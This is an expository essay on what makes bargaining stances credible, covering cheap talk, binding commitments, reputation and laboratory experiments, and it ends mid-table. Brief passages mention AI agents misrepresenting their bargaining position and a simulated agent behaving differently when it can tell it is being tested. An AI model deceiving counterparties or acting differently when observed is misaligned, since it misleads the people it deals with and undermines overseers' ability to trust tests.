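# Announced bargaining positions and verifiable policies: what makes a bargainer's stance credible

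## Why being believed matters in bargaining

In bargaining, parties who would all gain from an agreement settle how to divide the gain. A firm and a union, for example, both lose from a strike but disagree about the wage. Many possible agreements would leave both sides better off than no agreement, but among these, more for one side means less for the other. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that logic alone doesn't determine which of these agreements they will reach. Each side would accept a smaller share rather than walk away, and each knows this about the other. The outcome therefore depends on expectations, with one side conceding because it thinks the other will not.

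A bargainer can therefore gain by making the other side expect firmness, but anyone can claim to be firm. Someone who would accept 5 can say "I will refuse anything below 6" as easily as someone who would turn it down. Game theorists have long known this problem. It has taken a new form now that AI agents bargain for people, because another party can in principle read or run a program before dealing with it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for the company's staff, AI agents represented both the buyers and the sellers.

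### A game over 12 euros

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment on a game small enough to solve by hand. Two players divide 12 euros, in whole euros. The proposer names a split, and the responder accepts or refuses it but cannot make a counter-offer. If the responder refuses, the proposer gets 2 euros, the responder gets nothing, and the other 10 euros are lost.

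Suppose that both players care only about their own money and know this about each other. The game can be solved backward, starting with the responder's choice. If the proposer offers 1 euro, the responder accepts because rejecting would leave it with 0, and it would accept any larger offer for the same reason. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 and keeps 11. (If the responder also accepts when it is indifferent, the proposer can offer 0 and keep all 12, which is Chlaß and Miettinen's benchmark. The calculations below use the 11–1 split so that they don't depend on what an indifferent responder does.) A responder that will accept any positive offer, whatever it said beforehand, is an *unbound* responder.

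The unbound responder can threaten to refuse, which would cost the proposer 9 euros and the responder only 1. But the responder decides after the offer is made, when refusing gains them nothing. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg described threats in general as inherently implausible, because carrying them out hurts the threatener too. He listed four ways around this: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing (or being) irrational.

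In a variant of the first way, the responder picks a number before the proposer moves. The proposer sees it, and the computer blocks any agreement that would give the responder less. The responder does best to pick 10, because a demand of 11 would leave the proposer 1 euro, less than the 2 euros from an impasse. With a demand of 10, the proposer gets 2 euros from either an agreement or an impasse. Chlaß and Miettinen assume that an indifferent player chooses the outcome with more money in total, so the predicted split is 2 for the proposer and 10 for the responder. Without that assumption, the responder can ask for 9, which leaves the proposer 3 and a strict reason to agree.

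If players care only about money, a responder who gives up the ability to accept a low offer should get almost everything instead of almost nothing. But participants in the laboratory committed themselves to about 6.4 euros on average.

### Irreversible, and known to be

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "$16,000 and no more" doesn't persuade the seller, who knows both figures. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost the buyer $21,001, which is more than the house is worth, so the buyer would rather walk away. Any forfeit of $4,000 or more would work, because that is the gap between the house's value to the buyer and the $16,000 price. Once the buyer shows the seller the bet, the seller has to choose between accepting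 $16,000 and losing the sale.

The example works only if the commitment is irreversible. Schelling describes the essence of the tactic as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". The committed side must also communicate the commitment reliably, so that the other side sees it and understands what it implies.

A commitment that seems irreversible can still be undone. The third party to the bet collects nothing if the house sells at $16,000, so the seller can offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party should accept, which frees the buyer and restarts the bargaining. Schelling concluded that such a bet binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach, or that the buyer has spread the bet over so many people that buying them all out would cost too much.

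In the plain version of the 12-euro game, only the second condition fails. The responder typed in its *minimum acceptable offer*, the smallest share it would accept, before the proposer moved, and the computer enforced that number. But the proposer did not see it, and that is enough to bring the prediction back to the lopsided split in the proposer's favour. A hidden minimum cannot influence the offer, so a responder that sets it high only risks turning down money. A secret commitment is therefore worse than none. If the proposer offers 1, a responder secretly bound to refuse less than 10 gets 0, while an unbound responder would get 1.

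Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, finds something similar for contracts. In the model, a borrower promises to repay an investor and loses an endowment to the investor in case of default. A larger endowment makes default less tempting and the promise more believable, so it can get the borrower a better deal when investors can see it. When investors cannot see endowments, Li proves that every borrower does exactly as well as the one with the smallest endowment would if everyone could see it. Disclosure therefore helps in Li's model only if it rules out the worst case that the other side would otherwise have to allow for. The proof assumes that the two sides deal only once and restricts what the investor may infer from an unexpected offer, and earlier models of repeated relationships reached the opposite result. It also concerns promises to pay, which differ somewhat from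 threats to refuse.

Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Bargaining there is trivial because whoever says the words first wins. He thought it remarkable that the real world has no simple, universal device of this kind, and that who can commit, and how, depends mostly on particular institutions.

### What talk, policies and checks supply

An *announcement* is a statement of what one will do that the speaker can make or break without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as talk that does not directly affect payoffs, though it can affect them indirectly if the listener acts on it. An announcement fails the first condition because it leaves every option open. It also does badly on the second, because a bound and an unbound responder can use the same words, so the listener cannot tell which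 is speaking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with other organisations' agents, applies the term *cheap talk* to an agent that misrepresents its bargaining position to get an agreement.

A *commitment* is an arrangement that removes the option of backing down or makes it too damaging to choose. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) defines pre-commitment more narrowly, as an explicit choice to restrict one's future actions. The wider definition is more useful here because it covers the house bet, where the buyer can still pay $17,000 but no longer wants to. It also covers a public statement that the speaker could not go back on without an intolerable loss of reputation, which Schelling rightly counted as a commitment. A commitment meets the first condition by definition, but whether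 it meets the second depends on what the other side can see.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies an agent's response to every offer it might receive. In the 12-euro game, a responder's policy is a list of thirteen answers, one for each offer from 0 to 12. If a responder who accepts one offer would also accept any larger offer, a single number can describe the policy, the minimum acceptable offer. A responder with a minimum of 6 refuses offers from 0 to 5 and accepts offers of 6 or more.

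Everyone who bargains has a policy in this sense, even if it is vague. An AI agent's policy is unusual because it lies in software that someone else could examine. Schelling noted that a *principal*, the person or firm for whom an agent bargains, gains commitment power by giving a human agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, provided that the other side can see both the instructions and their inflexibility. A policy does not automatically meet these conditions, since the principal may be able to rewrite it at any moment and the other side may never see it.

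*Inspection* means learning a policy by reading the agent's code, its instructions or its weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves). The idea goes back to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on "program equilibrium", in which players submit programs that can read one another's source code before they act. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that the reader may be unable to inspect the code fully, and that someone may modify it after the inspection. The first weakness is a failure of communication, and the second is a failure of irreversibility.

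*Simulation* means finding out an agent's policy by running a copy of the agent in the situation in question. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. The paper likens this to giving up payoff so that the other player can commit. Its model assumes that the agent either cannot tell that it is in a simulation or cannot react to the fact. If that assumption is false, the simulation shows how the agent behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves in the actual bargaining. A simulation, like an inspection, also does not by itself stop the principal from sending a different agent.

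The two methods are not interchangeable, and an agent open to one is not necessarily open to the other. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä defines commitment ability as the ability to give others a model of one's future behaviour that matches one's own model or one's genuine intentions. This mostly concerns the second condition. Leskelä adds that being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not mean being able to simulate or verify them in a specific bargain, especially when one side is much more capable than the other.

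### How sure the other side has to be

So far the proposer has known whether the responder is bound. Usually the proposer will be unsure, and we can use the 12-euro game to calculate how confident it must be that the responder is bound before it will meet a given demand.

Suppose the responder says it will refuse anything below m euros, where m lies between 2 and 10. The proposer thinks this is true with probability q. With probability 1 − q, the responder is unbound and will accept any positive offer. The proposer has only two sensible options. It can offer m, which both kinds of responder accept, and keep 12 − m. Or it can offer 1, which leaves it with 11 if the responder is unbound and 2 if the responder is bound. Offering an amount in between is wasteful. If the demand is 6, for example, a bound responder refuses 3 just as it refuses 1, and an unbound responder gets 2 euros more than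 necessary.

Conceding is at least as good as offering 1 when

12 − m ≥ 11(1 − q) + 2q

The right-hand side equals 11 − 9q, so the condition becomes

q ≥ (m − 1)/9

This threshold is the *break-even belief*, the lowest probability of the stance being binding at which the proposer does best to concede. The numerator is what the proposer gives up by conceding to a responder that would have accepted 1 euro. The denominator is what the proposer loses by offering 1 euro to a responder whose stance is binding, which is 11 minus 2.

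| Demand (m) | Proposer keeps if it concedes | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1/9 (11%) |
| 4 | 8 | 3/9 (33%) |
| 6 | 6 | 5/9 (56%) |
| 8 | 4 | 7/9 (78%) |
| 9 | 3 | 8/9 (89%) |
| 10 | 2 | 1 (100%) |

The responder can get an equal split if the proposer thinks it somewhat more likely than not that the responder is bound. A demand of 10 euros, the best demand under a fully visible commitment, works only if the proposer is certain. A proposer who is 99% sure still does better by offering 1 euro, which yields 2.09 euros on average, than by conceding, which yields 2.

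Rearranged, the formula gives the largest demand worth conceding at a given level of belief q, which is 1 + 9q, rounded down to a whole euro. This is 5 euros at q = 0.5 and 9 euros at q = 0.9, so evidence that raises the proposer's belief from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 4 euros to the responder. A responder can also lose money by demanding too much. At q = 0.6, the proposer concedes to a demand of 6 euros but answers a demand of 7 with an offer of 1, which a responder that really is bound has to reject, so it gets nothing.

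In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) worked out a threshold of this kind for nuclear deterrence. His "critical risk" is the probability of an American strike at which Soviet leaders, given their payoffs, would be indifferent between striking and waiting. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and moving the other side takes stronger evidence when its fallback is better. For example, if an impasse left the proposer with 5 euros instead of 2, the threshold's denominator would fall from 9 to 6, and a demand of 6 would need a belief of 5/6.

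The formula assumes a proposer that cares only about its average winnings. One that dislikes risk would concede at a lower q, and one that resents the demand might not concede at all. The formula also allows for only two kinds of responder, but a real one might say 6 and hold out for only 4, which would make an offer of 4 worth considering. Finally, it assumes that only the responder can commit. If both sides can, and neither knows what the other has done, they may bind themselves to incompatible demands, as in Schelling's example of two bargainers whose binding letters cross in the post.

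The formula also takes q as given and the same for every demand. But an unbound responder can name any figure that a bound one can, and if every unbound responder names the same figure as the bound ones, hearing it gives the proposer no reason to revise its belief about which kind it faces.

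## When an announcement alone can be believed

An announcement is the easiest way to convey a stance, so a bargainer should first work out whether one is enough. In the 12-euro game, it isn't. Suppose that 30 of 100 responders are bound to refuse anything below 6 euros and the other 70 are unbound. The proposer knows these numbers but can't tell the responders apart, so it puts the probability of facing a bound one at 0.3. A refusal leaves the proposer 2 euros, so offering 6 makes sense only if that probability is at least 5/9. The proposer therefore offers 1 euro.

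Now suppose the responders speak first, and all 30 bound responders and 10 of the unbound ones say "I will refuse anything below 6". Of the 40 who say it, 30 mean it, so the proposer should offer 6 to anyone who says it. But the other 60 unbound responders are getting 1 euro and could get 6 by saying the same sentence. As they join in, the share of speakers who mean it falls. With 24 unbound responders saying it, the share is 30 out of 54, which is exactly 5/9. If any more join in, the proposer goes back to offering 1. Even then, an unbound responder has no reason to keep quiet, because it can still take the 1 euro after making the threat. If all 70 make the threat, the proposer's belief that a speaker is bound is back at 0.3.

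Choosing better words doesn't help, because both kinds of responder want an offer of 6 and will use whatever words are most likely to produce one. If some words worked, both kinds would use them, or others that worked equally well, and the proposer would still face the original mix of 30 and 70. It would concede to that mix only if it was willing to concede before anyone spoke.

### When the speaker would not want to exaggerate too far

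Talk can still inform a listener when the two sides' interests partly coincide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. In equilibrium the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges can be narrower when their preferences are closer.

Farrell and Rabin explain the result with a worker, Sally, whose employer sets both her pay and her workload according to how able it thinks she is. Sally would like the employer to overrate her a little, so that it pays her more, but not so much that it gives her work she can't handle. Suppose her ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she would most like the employer to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. The employer then can't rely on an exact claim, because she would add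 10 points if it believed her, and 20 if it subtracted 10 from whatever she said.

But a vague claim can work. Suppose Sally says only "below 30" or "above 30", and the employer treats her as a 15 or a 65, the middle of each range. If her ability is 20, she wants the employer to think it is 30, so she truthfully says "below 30" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. If her ability is 35, she wants the employer to think it is 45, so she truthfully says "above 30". The line has to fall at 30 because a worker of exactly that ability wants the employer to think it is 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. If Sally wanted to overstate her ability by only 5 points, she could report one of three ranges. If she wanted to overstate it by 25 or more, no dividing line would work and the employer would learn nothing.

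An unbound responder in the 12-euro game wants the proposer to think it is bound. If the proposer believes this, nothing bad happens to the responder, unlike someone who ends up in a job that is too hard.

### Two tests for a statement of intent

Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A statement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is *self-committing* if the listener's belief in it would give the speaker a reason to carry it out.

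In their example of a statement that passes both tests, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants. Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2". She wants Roberto to believe her only if she is going there, so the statement is self-signalling. If she thinks he believes her, she expects to find him there and so has every reason to go. Roberto can therefore believe her.

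The threat to refuse anything below 6 euros fails the first test, since an unbound responder would gain 5 euros if the proposer believed it. It passes the second test as literally defined. Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-committing when the announced action and the listener's best reply form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its plan alone. If the proposer believes the threat and offers 6 euros, the responder accepts and never has to carry it out. But a threat matters because of what the responder would do after a low offer, and an unbound responder would still accept 1 euro despite the announcement.

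Suppose both players instead write down their claims at the same time, and each gets what it claimed if the claims total 12 or less, but both get nothing if they total more. Now "I will write 8" is much more credible. If the other player believes it and writes 4, the speaker's best claim is 8. A speaker who secretly planned to write 6 would still get only 6, and one who planned to write 10 would get nothing. Talk can therefore favour one side when neither player sees the other's move before making its own.

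An announcement is easier to believe when only one side makes one. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or a prize fight. An announcement by either passes both tests. But if each announces a different event, the two statements cancel out and the couple still don't know where to meet. Two bargainers who both say "I will write 8" would be in the same position.

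A statement can also pass one test and fail another. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but a hunter who goes for stag alone catches nothing. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag wants to do the same. It is not self-signalling in Farrell and Rabin's version, where a hunter after rabbits catches 8 if the other hunts stag and only 7 if the other is after rabbits too. Even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits therefore wants the other to hunt stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the listener should ignore the statement. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that his argument had force but suspected that talking would still help the hunters a good deal.

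Talk can fail even when an announcement passes both tests. If the listener ignores every announcement, the speaker has no reason to choose one over another, so the announcements carry no information and the listener is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game of this kind has one. Farrell and Rabin considered this outcome absurd when two people share a language and neither has a reason to lie, as in the restaurant example.

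### Why a bargainer might admit to being keen

Bargainers disagree about the price, but they both lose if a worthwhile deal never happens. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, built a model on this shared interest. Only the buyer knows what the item is worth to them, and only the seller knows the lowest price worth accepting. Before they bargain, each says whether they are keen to trade. If neither claims to be keen, they part without bargaining. Otherwise each writes down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

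A seller who admits to being keen makes a deal more likely but can expect a worse price. How a seller weighs the two depends on what the item is worth to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller who sounds keen gets a price of 5 with probability 0.9, while one who sounds reluctant gets 7 with probability 0.5. A seller to whom the item is worth nothing expects to gain 4.5 from sounding keen and 3.5 from sounding reluctant. A seller to whom it is worth 4 gains only 1 from a sale at 5 but 3 from a sale at 7, so it expects 0.9 from sounding keen and 1.5 from sounding reluctant. With these numbers, sellers who value the item below 2.5 do better to sound keen, and those who value it above 2.5 do better to sound reluctant. The buyer therefore learns something about the seller's value from the announcement, even though each seller is acting in its own interest.

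In the 12-euro game, by contrast, an unbound responder risks nothing by pretending to be bound. The proposer can't leave to find a more willing partner, and at worst it will offer 1, which the responder would have got anyway.

Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found this trade-off on eBay. They studied 10.5 million listings of collectibles priced between $50 and $550, posted between June 2012 and May 2013, on which buyers could pay the asking price or make an offer. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12% lower than items at nearby prices but were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. At $200, for example, the average first offer was $9 to $11 lower. Sellers could have avoided the lower offers by asking slightly more or less, but even very experienced sellers often chose round numbers.

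Backus and colleagues argue that a round price signals to buyers that the seller is willing to cut the price to sell sooner. Sellers who used round prices were more likely to accept a given offer, and those who turned one down made milder counter-offers. Buyers' search behaviour suggested that they understood the signal. The signal is credible because patient sellers don't want to attract low offers and impatient sellers don't want to wait for high ones.

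A round asking price seems to lower offers by itself, even if sellers also tend to put round prices on worse items. To separate the two effects, Backus and colleagues used British listings that American buyers could also see. Americans saw the same photographs and description, but an item listed at £100 appeared to them at a dollar price that wasn't round. British buyers offered about £2 less than the comparison with American buyers would predict.

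Buyers find a round asking price believable as an admission of weakness. A precise price suggests firmness only because so many flexible sellers prefer a round one. If every seller cared only about price, they would all choose precise numbers, and buyers could no longer use the number to tell them apart. Even when the signal works, buyers learn only what kind of seller they probably face, and that seller can still accept any offer.

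Free-form messages can help too. In May 2016, eBay's German site let desktop users, but not mobile users, attach a message to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups and estimated that messages reduced the rate of bargaining breakdown by 14% among people who sent them because the option became available. People adopted messages immediately, but the benefit came gradually as repeat users learned what to write. This is good evidence that talk helps people reach deals, but not that anyone believed a threat.

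### Talking about priorities

In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) asked what talk can do when a seller can commit only to a posted price. The buyer and seller may exchange messages for as many rounds as they like. The seller then posts a price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it.

With a single good, talk cannot make either side better off. In one example, the good is worth $100, $50 or $10 to the buyer, with probabilities of 5%, 30% and 65%, and costs the seller either $40 or nothing. Without talk, the seller charges $50 whatever the cost. Suppose the buyer proposes to say "A" if the value is $100 or $10 and "B" if it is $50. On hearing "A", a seller with a cost of $40 would charge $100 and a seller with no cost would charge $10. If the buyer kept to this, the seller's average profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's average gain from $2.50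 to $2.70. But a buyer who values the good at $50 would say "A" instead, because "B" leads to a price of $50 and "A" might lead to a price of $10.

But a buyer who values the good at $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and can expect to gain $24 by saying "A". The seller can see this, so the code fails even though both sides would have liked it to work. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that no other scheme does better. Any equilibrium in which the two sides talk has the same payoffs as another in which neither learns anything from the talk. Their result is compatible with that of Farrell and Gibbons, in whose model both sides name a price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's setting is closer to the 12-euro game, where one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse.

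Talk becomes useful again when the buyer has something to reveal besides how much they would pay. In another example, a dealer has one car, red or blue, which cost $30. Half the buyers would pay $40 for a car in their favourite colour and nothing for the other colour. The rest would pay $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. If the buyer says nothing, the dealer does best to charge $46. If the buyer first names a favourite colour and the car matches it, the dealer cuts the price to $40 to sell to both kinds of buyer. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain from $0.50 to $2. As long as both colours are equally likely, a buyer gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

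The seller can also benefit from the buyer's talk. In an example with two goods, the seller asks the buyer which one they value more and sets prices after hearing the answer. This raises the seller's average profit from $335 to $339 and lowers the buyer's average gain from $15 to $11. The buyer would rather say nothing, but the seller can treat silence as an answer. If the seller could commit to a complete pricing scheme in advance, it would make $342, so asking the buyer gives it a little over half the gain from commitment.

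When a bargainer has several issues to settle, the other side may believe "delivery matters more to me than price" but not "I won't go below 6." Revealing that priority may also get the bargainer a worse deal.

### Reputation

A threat stops being cheap talk, and can become credible, if backing down would damage the speaker's reputation.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models a potentially long negotiation in which each side has a small probability of being obstinate. An obstinate bargainer always demands a fixed share and accepts only offers that give it at least that much. All other bargainers are flexible but can pretend to be obstinate. Both sides state their demands, and if these are incompatible, each waits for the other to give in while delay reduces the value of the deal. A bargainer that departs from the obstinate demand reveals that it was pretending. If the two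 sides can make offers often, it then concedes almost at once, so it gains little by backing down only partway.

Suppose that in this model two equally patient bargainers each demand 60% of the value, and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. Neither gives in at the start. Each then concedes at a random time, at a rate that leaves the other just willing to wait. A flexible bargainer expects only 40% of the original value, the same as if it had conceded immediately. Two flexible bargainers therefore expect 80% between them and lose the other 20% to delay.

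If the first side's chance of being obstinate rises to 5%, the second side, still at 1%, starts behind. Each side grows more convinced that the other is obstinate as time passes without a concession, and in equilibrium both must become certain at the same moment. The second side can catch up only by conceding at the outset with probability 80%, so that obstinate bargainers make up 5% of the cases in which it holds out. The first side now expects 56% and the second still expects 40%. A small difference in reputation therefore has a large effect on the outcome, even though both sides are almost certainly bluffing.

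In this model, obstinacy hurts even a bargainer who is only pretending, because the pretence works by waiting. Abreu and Gul show that the delay disappears as obstinate bargainers become very rare, provided each side can plausibly imitate a wide range of demands. The more patient side then gets the larger share. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that participants did imitate obstinate bargainers.

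All of this happens within one negotiation, and it can't happen in the 12-euro game, which allows only one offer. A responder that plays repeatedly against different proposers could build a reputation from one deal to the next. Refusing an offer of 1 euro costs it 1 euro today. If the refusal persuades the next proposer to offer 6 euros instead of 1, the responder gains 5. With one more deal to come, refusing therefore pays if it raises the chance of that higher offer by more than 20 percentage points. With many deals to come, a smaller increase is enough. In the final deal, an unbound responder no longer benefits from its reputation, so it will accept any offer above zero.

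Past behaviour seems to help predict whether a bargainer will hold firm. Send and Serena (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, examined millions of eBay negotiations and found that sellers who had repeated the same asking price before were more likely to do it again. A buyer who could see that history would have some reason to believe the seller's claim to be firm.

A reputation from earlier deals makes a threat credible only if later counterparties can see the record and know that it belongs to the party they are dealing with. If a responder can open a new account for free, it can back down under one name and return under another, so proposers have little reason to believe a newcomer's threats. An AI agent's principal can do the opposite, keeping the name but changing the agent's instructions, so the agent's past refusals may reflect a policy that no longer exists.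 Those refusals are still some evidence if the principal has a stable identity and would lose future business by letting its agents back down.

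## Announcements and binding commitments in experiments

In theory, a responder gains nothing by threatening to refuse a low offer unless it visibly binds itself to the threat, in which case it gets almost everything. In laboratory experiments, however, some people give in to threats that aren't binding, and responders who can bind themselves ask for much less than they could get in theory.

### Free threats and binding threats

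Palacio García (2011), in *Análisis de las Decisiones Individuales en Contextos de Negociación*, separated the effect of talk from the effect of commitment with a game that 148 students played at the University of Granada. One player moves first and the other replies. Each can be tough or soft, with these results in euros:

| | Second mover soft | Second mover tough |
|---|---|---|
| First mover soft | 5 each | First gets 4, second gets 8 |
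| First mover tough | First gets 8, second gets 4 | 2 each |

If the first mover plays tough, the second mover earns 4 euros by playing soft and only 2 by playing tough. The first mover can foresee a soft reply, so it plays tough and gets 8. The second mover would like to say "I will be tough whatever you do", because if the first mover believed this, it would play soft and settle for 4. But this threat has the same weakness as the responder's threat in the 12-euro game, since carrying it out after a tough move costs the second mover 2 euros. Giving in to the threat earns the first mover 4, while defying it earns 2 if the threat is binding and 8 if it isn't, so the first mover breaks even when it believes the probability that the threat is binding is 2/3.

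Some students played without messages. In another group, second movers could announce how they would answer each move and then do as they pleased. In a third group, they could also mark the message as final, in which case the computer carried it out. Everyone played one round and then, unexpectedly, ten more, each with a new partner.

In the single game, the three groups did not differ significantly. By the tenth of the later rounds they had moved far apart:

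| Result in the last round | No messages | Free messages | Messages that could bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second mover gets 8, first gets 4 | 7% | 27% | 48% |
| 5 each | 0% | 3% | 28% |
| Second mover gets 4, first gets 8 | 87% | 53% | 17% |
| 2 each | 7% | 17% | 7% |
| Second mover's average | €4.1 | €4.8 | €6.1 |

There is strong statistical evidence of a gain from binding messages, but only weak evidence, over all ten rounds, of a small gain from free messages (€4.5 against €4.1).

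First movers played soft 11% of the time when there were no messages, 32% of the time after a nonbinding threat, and 74% of the time after a threat marked as final. In the group that could make threats final, a threat the sender left open still worked 48% of the time. This is odd because choosing not to make a threat final gives the other side a reason to doubt it.

Many second movers preferred a gentler message, "I will do whatever you do". When they made it binding, 94% of first movers played soft and each side got 5. When it was not binding, 44% of first movers played soft, and senders broke 36% of these promises, mostly by playing tough against someone who had just trusted them. First movers who had been lied to were less likely to play soft in the next round, even though they faced a different person, so a lie also hurt the next sender.

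Pairs also earned less in total with free messages, averaging €9.8 over the ten rounds compared with €10.6 without them. Some second movers carried out threats that the other side had not believed.

Palacio García ran the experiment again with second movers who fixed their answer to each possible move before seeing what the first mover did. Binding messages helped here too, but senders of nonbinding messages kept their word less often than those who replied to an actual move. Palacio García attributes the difference partly to emotion, since someone who has just faced a tough move may be annoyed enough to punish it, while someone answering beforehand is calmer.

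### When a free threat deters

*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) provides the best evidence on threats that cost nothing to make. In its game, a defender faces eight potential entrants, one after another. Each entrant decides whether to challenge, and the defender fights or concedes to those who do. A third of the defenders earn more by fighting than by conceding, and the rest earn less. Entrants know these odds and can see how the defender treated earlier challengers.

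The participants played the whole sequence five times without messages. Defenders could then send each entrant a private message saying whether they would fight. No later entrant saw the message, so acting against it could not damage the defender's reputation for honesty.

Without messages, 83% of the first entrants challenged the defender, compared with 38% after a threat. If no one had challenged in the first round, the second entrant challenged every time when there were no messages and 52% of the time after a threat. Threats then stopped deterring entrants, and by the later rounds they made entrants slightly more likely to challenge. Entrants had the defender's record by then and seem to have relied on it.

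The defenders' incentives make this apparent failure of the theory less surprising. A weak defender who concedes to the first entrant reveals its weakness to the other seven, so it already has good reason to fight early. The standard analysis therefore predicts that early entrants will stay out whether or not they have been threatened. By that analysis, the 83% who challenged were making a mistake, and the threat may have helped later participants avoid it. Tingley and Walter similarly suggest that a threat shows the entrant that the defender understands the game. A single round of the 12-euro game gives the responder no incentive to build a reputation.

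Some of their results are harder to explain this way. Even when a defender had already conceded to someone, a threat lowered the rate of challenges from 95% to 85%. Defenders in that position also fought 17% of the time when they could send messages and less than 3% when they could not. Tingley and Walter mention that some people may dislike lying or want to be consistent. Such people are slightly bound by their own words, and a listener can reasonably take that into account.

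Everyone played without messages first, so some of the fall in challenges may come from practice. Defenders appeared more willing to fight in the first round after threatening, but this finding rests on only 16 defenders and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. Tingley and Walter also describe an earlier ultimatum experiment by Croson, Boles and Murnighan in which free talk helped bargainers in the short run, but partners later punished those who had lied.

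### What people do with a perfect commitment

In the 12-euro experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, a stance is certain to be binding. The 288 participants kept the same role for 16 rounds and never met the same partner twice. A third played the plain game with its hidden minimum, and another third played the version with a visible commitment by the responder. In the remaining sessions, both players committed at the same time and saw each other's number before the proposer made an offer.

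| Estimate for the last round, in euros | Hidden minimum | Responder commits | Both commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's minimum or commitment | 4.0 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Responder's earnings | 3.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Proposer's earnings | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.1 |

(The estimates come from separate regressions, so the earnings need not add up exactly. The method also treats a choice of 6 as anything from 6 to 6.99, which pushes the first row up a little.)

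Responders could have demanded 10, but none did. The most common commitment was 6, and when only responders could commit, only about a fifth of them asked for 7 or more. Proposers in the plain game had the corresponding advantage and made more use of it. They kept about 60% of the money on average, and their demands grew with experience.

Commitment raised the responder's earnings by about 2.3 euros and barely reduced the proposer's. This gain came from deals that would otherwise have failed. In the plain game, the proposer had to guess what the responder would accept and often guessed too low. With a visible commitment, the proposer no longer had to guess. By the last round, a deal was 21 percentage points more likely than in the plain game if the responder could commit and 26 points more likely if both could. Nearly all late rounds with commitments ended in a deal. A believable stance can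 therefore help the other side too, if the demand is moderate.

Why did responders stop at 6? Chlaß and Miettinen think that they may have expected proposers to punish a greedy commitment, and they show how this could work with a simple model of reciprocity. Suppose a proposer who faces a demand above 6 resents it and counts each euro the responder gets as a loss of θ euros to itself, where θ lies between 0 and 1. If the proposer meets a demand of c, its satisfaction is (12 − c) − θc. If it lets the deal fail, it keeps 2 euros and the responder gets nothing. It therefore prefers failure when

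c > 10/(1 + θ)

With θ = 2/3, the right-hand side is 6, and the proposer blocks every demand above an even split. With θ = 1/4, it is 8, and the proposer meets a demand of 8 but not 9. A proposer who cares only about money has θ = 0 and meets a demand of 10, as in the standard prediction.

Chlaß and Miettinen find that θ = 2/3 fits their data quite well. But if that value had held for every proposer, every commitment of 7 or more would have failed. About a fifth of late commitments were that high, and nearly all late rounds ended in a deal, so most of these commitments must have succeeded. Many responders who asked for 6 could probably have got a little more.

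Letting both sides commit did not produce a clash of incompatible demands. Proposers had nothing to gain by committing, since they could wait for the responder's number and then match it. Most committed anyway, and by the end almost everyone on both sides had chosen 5 or 6. An even split was an obvious point of agreement. Two firms negotiating a contract may have no such point and may disagree about what is fair.

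### How much backing down has to cost

The computer in that experiment made backing down impossible. Outside the laboratory, a bargainer can usually back down but faces a penalty, such as a forfeit or embarrassment. Chen, Wang and Zong (2024), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose the size of that penalty. Each responder named a minimum acceptable offer and a *cost of backing down*, which the responder would pay for accepting less than the minimum. The proposer saw both numbers before making an offer.

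The 12-euro game shows when such a cost makes a threat binding. Suppose the responder names a minimum of 6 euros and must pay 2 euros if it accepts less. If the proposer offers 5, the responder will accept, because it keeps 3 euros after paying the cost and would get nothing by refusing. It will also accept 4, which leaves 2, and 3, which leaves 1. An offer of 2 would leave it with nothing either way. A proposer who works this out offers 3, and the responder ends up with 1 euro, the same as it would have got with no commitment.

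| Cost of backing down, with a minimum of 6 | Proposer's best offer | Proposer keeps | Responder ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
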